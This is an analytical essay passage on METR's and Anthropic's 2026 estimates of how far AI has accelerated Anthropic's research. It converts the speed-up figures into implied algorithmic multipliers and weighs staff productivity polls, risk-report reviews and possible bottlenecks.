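Estimates of the speed-up had been rising all autumn. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the three recent ones finished training between July and October.

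Those unreleased models are the main evidence against the view that Anthropic's progress jumped only once, with Claude Mythos, a larger model than its predecessors, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders can't test these models, and the public models alone could support that view.

### The algorithmic multiplier this implies

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute. Anthropic's year is therefore close to the case this report examines, in which algorithmic progress accelerates while compute keeps growing, but no faster than before.

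The growth formula converts the overall speed-up into an algorithmic multiplier, *m*. METR did not make this calculation, and it requires assumptions that Anthropic's published data can't confirm. Suppose the company's algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, its training compute grew 4.5-fold a year both before and after October 2025, and the AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. An overall speed-up of 1.9 then implies an *m* of about 3.1.

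The table's last column shows how fast progress would have been, as a multiple of the old pace, if algorithms had improved just as quickly but training compute had not grown.

| Overall speed-up | Source of the figure | Implied *m* | Pace without growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | Low end of the interval | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1.9 | Central estimate | 3.1 | 1.3 |
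| 2.8 | High end of the interval | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 3.0 | High end of METR's judgement | 5.7 | 2.4 |

On these assumptions, growth in training compute contributed 58% of the old pace, so algorithms could have made up for a freeze in compute if the overall speed-up was at least 1.58 times. The central estimate of the speed-up is above 1.58, but the low estimates are below it.

The result depends on how fast algorithms were already improving. If efficiency was rising tenfold a year, a speed-up of 1.9 needs an *m* of only 2.5, and progress without growth in training compute would have been 1.5 times the old pace. The result is less favourable if many algorithmic gains depend on scale. In the earlier example, efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, but only a 1.5-fold gain is independent of growing compute. Research on that part would have had to become more than six times faster to produce the 1.9 speed-up,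 and without growth in training compute, progress would have continued at roughly its old pace.

An *m* of 3.1 also implies that algorithmic efficiency, which used to triple in a year, rose about 31-fold in the year to October 2026. METR itself writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute growth, other inputs would have to grow remarkably to produce one.

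The research equation shows how much research effort this pace would require. After a year, efficiency is about ten times higher than it would have been on the old trend. If the return to research is 1 and λ is 1, further improvements are then ten times harder to find, so moving 3.1 times as fast takes about 32 times the research effort. If the return is 2, it takes ten times the effort. Both exceed the limit of 5.7 times that applies when ρ = −0.4 and experimental compute stays on its usual path. If the 1.9 is right, then either the return to research is higher than these values assume, or labour replaces experiments more easily, or Anthropic's researchers have been getting much more out of each experiment. Alternatively, the index may overstate progress.

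### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it calls this estimate very uncertain. AI would then supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the overall pace, and that 0.7 alone corresponds to an *m* of 2.7. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

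The most interesting objection, about what those other causes were, comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that continued into November 2026. It compares Anthropic's record with the rest of the industry's. On Epoch AI's index, the score of the best model from any company began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and has risen at a roughly constant rate since. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of that acceleration. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and this is visible on the ordinary index without any internal models.

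Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 change at OpenAI, because agents weren't yet good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the later change at Anthropic should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In that case, the two companies would each have had one doubling, about a year apart.

This explanation does not change the implied multiplier, because better training methods are algorithmic progress whoever finds them. An *m* of about 3 would still be evidence that algorithmic progress can speed up a great deal while compute growth does not. But the explanation does change what to expect next, since a new training method can raise the pace once, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, whereas AI's help with research should increase with every better model. Another year of data would help to distinguish the two explanations,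 because it is hard to explain a slope that keeps getting steeper by the late arrival of one method. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, but it lists them among the reasons its estimate might be too low and does not base its central figure on them.

METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the speed-up, may have been unusually slow. Late adoption of a major method could explain this. If a normal rate for the period was 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 points a year is a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

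The evidence of a recent acceleration is much weaker for the industry as a whole. If the best available model has improved at about the same rate since 2024, Anthropic's doubling mostly let it catch up with and overtake the leader. But nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic is now moving somewhat faster than OpenAI, so the industry's trend may still steepen.

dprkay doubts the straight lines on METR's chart. Using Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw it, dprkay followed only the largest model family that Anthropic had at each date. The points fit a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Anthropic had attributed the Mythos jump to human efforts, without giving details. A speed-up of 1.63 implies an *m* of about 2.5, which is just enough to make up for a freeze in training compute. The chart has too few points to choose between one steeper line and a jump with a moderate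 change of slope, although dprkay accepts METR's case against a jump alone.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees describe far larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

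Even so, 12 and 1.9 are closer than they look. If all of Anthropic's research labour became 12 times as productive, with the usual amount of experimental compute and equal weights for the two inputs, research effort would at first rise 2.6-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 3.5-fold at ρ = 0. Either increase would make overall progress roughly twice as fast. METR likewise describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling the pace. But a true gain of 4 would also produce a modest speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.4, so the interviews and surveys add little to what the index already shows.

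Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI began writing much of the code. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure nonetheless implies a large effect. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model he tries implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding is a third of research work and combines with the rest in a Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times the code doubles research output. The implied gain is higher still if code and other work can't easily replace each other, because researchers would have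 little use for eight times the code unless the rest of their research had also grown.

The weak point in this estimate is how much work a line of code represents. If AI takes two lines to do what a person did in one, the eightfold rise in lines is only a fourfold rise in work done, and the gain in the simple case drops from 2 to 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

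An earlier claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive met similar doubts. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim would mean that Anthropic valued its current AI help as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much.

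People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on whether they report speed or value. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times used above as a lower estimate of AI's help come from a survey of technical workers by METR (2026) and refer to the value of their work. The same respondents reported working three times as fast. METR expects speed to overstate value, presumably in part because people use AI for tasks that previously took too long to be worth doing. Asked with the same wording about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. This growth is steady, unlike the sudden doubling in Anthropic's Slack polls, though the respondents did not have Anthropic's internal models.

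### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's published view in August was more cautious than METR's in November. In its August risk report, as summarised by Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that better models no longer got noticeably better scores.

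METR reviewed both the public and a private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and it judged that the public report understated the acceleration under way.

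The two positions on speed are closer than they seem, because Anthropic compared its pace with a world without AI and METR compared it with the past. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, other improvements alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.2 times its past pace. Progress with AI would then be about 1.6 times as fast as without it, which is less than double. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, since AI was already helping a little during the period METR uses as its baseline. So METR's central estimates don't flatly contradict Anthropic's statement about doubling, and METR's criticism of the report must depend partly on the evidence Anthropic redacted.

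METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report, the February edition, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how they were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially well before AI automated all of it, and by November METR believed this was happening.

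Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. That analysis would at least allow a comparison of methods, although the company still has the same reasons to leave out the details.

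### Experimental compute and other bottlenecks

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it may have missed important ones.

The finding about experimental compute matters most here, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The published summary does not show how much compute experiments used, how fast that amount grew, or whether researchers had to wait for chips.

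That gap makes the implied multiplier hard to interpret. If Anthropic had moved chips from other uses to experiments, research effort would have risen for a reason unrelated to AI labour replacing compute. If experimental compute only kept its usual growth, the central estimate would be hard to reconcile with the view that labour is a poor substitute for compute. METR's estimates imply 2.7 for AI's part, which is above the ceiling of 2 at equal weights and ρ = −1, and just below the ceiling of 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 with a compute weight of two-thirds. At the low end of METR's range, however, AI's part is an *m* of about 1.6, which is below all of these ceilings.

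An absence of bottlenecks at Anthropic also does not show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because the company's compute was growing throughout. That growth could have hidden a limit on how much research labour a fixed supply can keep productive. Twelve months may also be too short for such a limit to appear, since a high one matters only after labour has grown enormously.

The newsletter thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal ratings of its research that Claude would lead the company's work by mid-2027 and come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that no bottleneck appears, so it isn't evidence that none will. Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed-up, though. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

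### Easily checked tasks and ordinary research

METR limits its claim of a doubling to well-specified tasks because the AECI measures tasks of this kind, whose answers a program or another language model can grade. Research also involves messier work, such as deciding which question is worth a month of compute, and the index may overstate progress on that work.

There is some evidence of such a gap in programming. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects reviewed recent AI agents' code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of it.

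A gap of this kind makes the estimate of 1.9 too high only if the gap has been widening. If half of all passing code had been unusable both last year and this year, progress on usable code would have accelerated just as much as progress on the benchmark. Ramez Naam believes that the gap has widened. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's task horizon with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completes in practice are far shorter than the forecasts imply. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

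Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures in the same detail. His evidence and METR's therefore come from different companies, and both could be right. METR also reports that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects, which is an error in the opposite direction.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic staff described early signs that it soon might.
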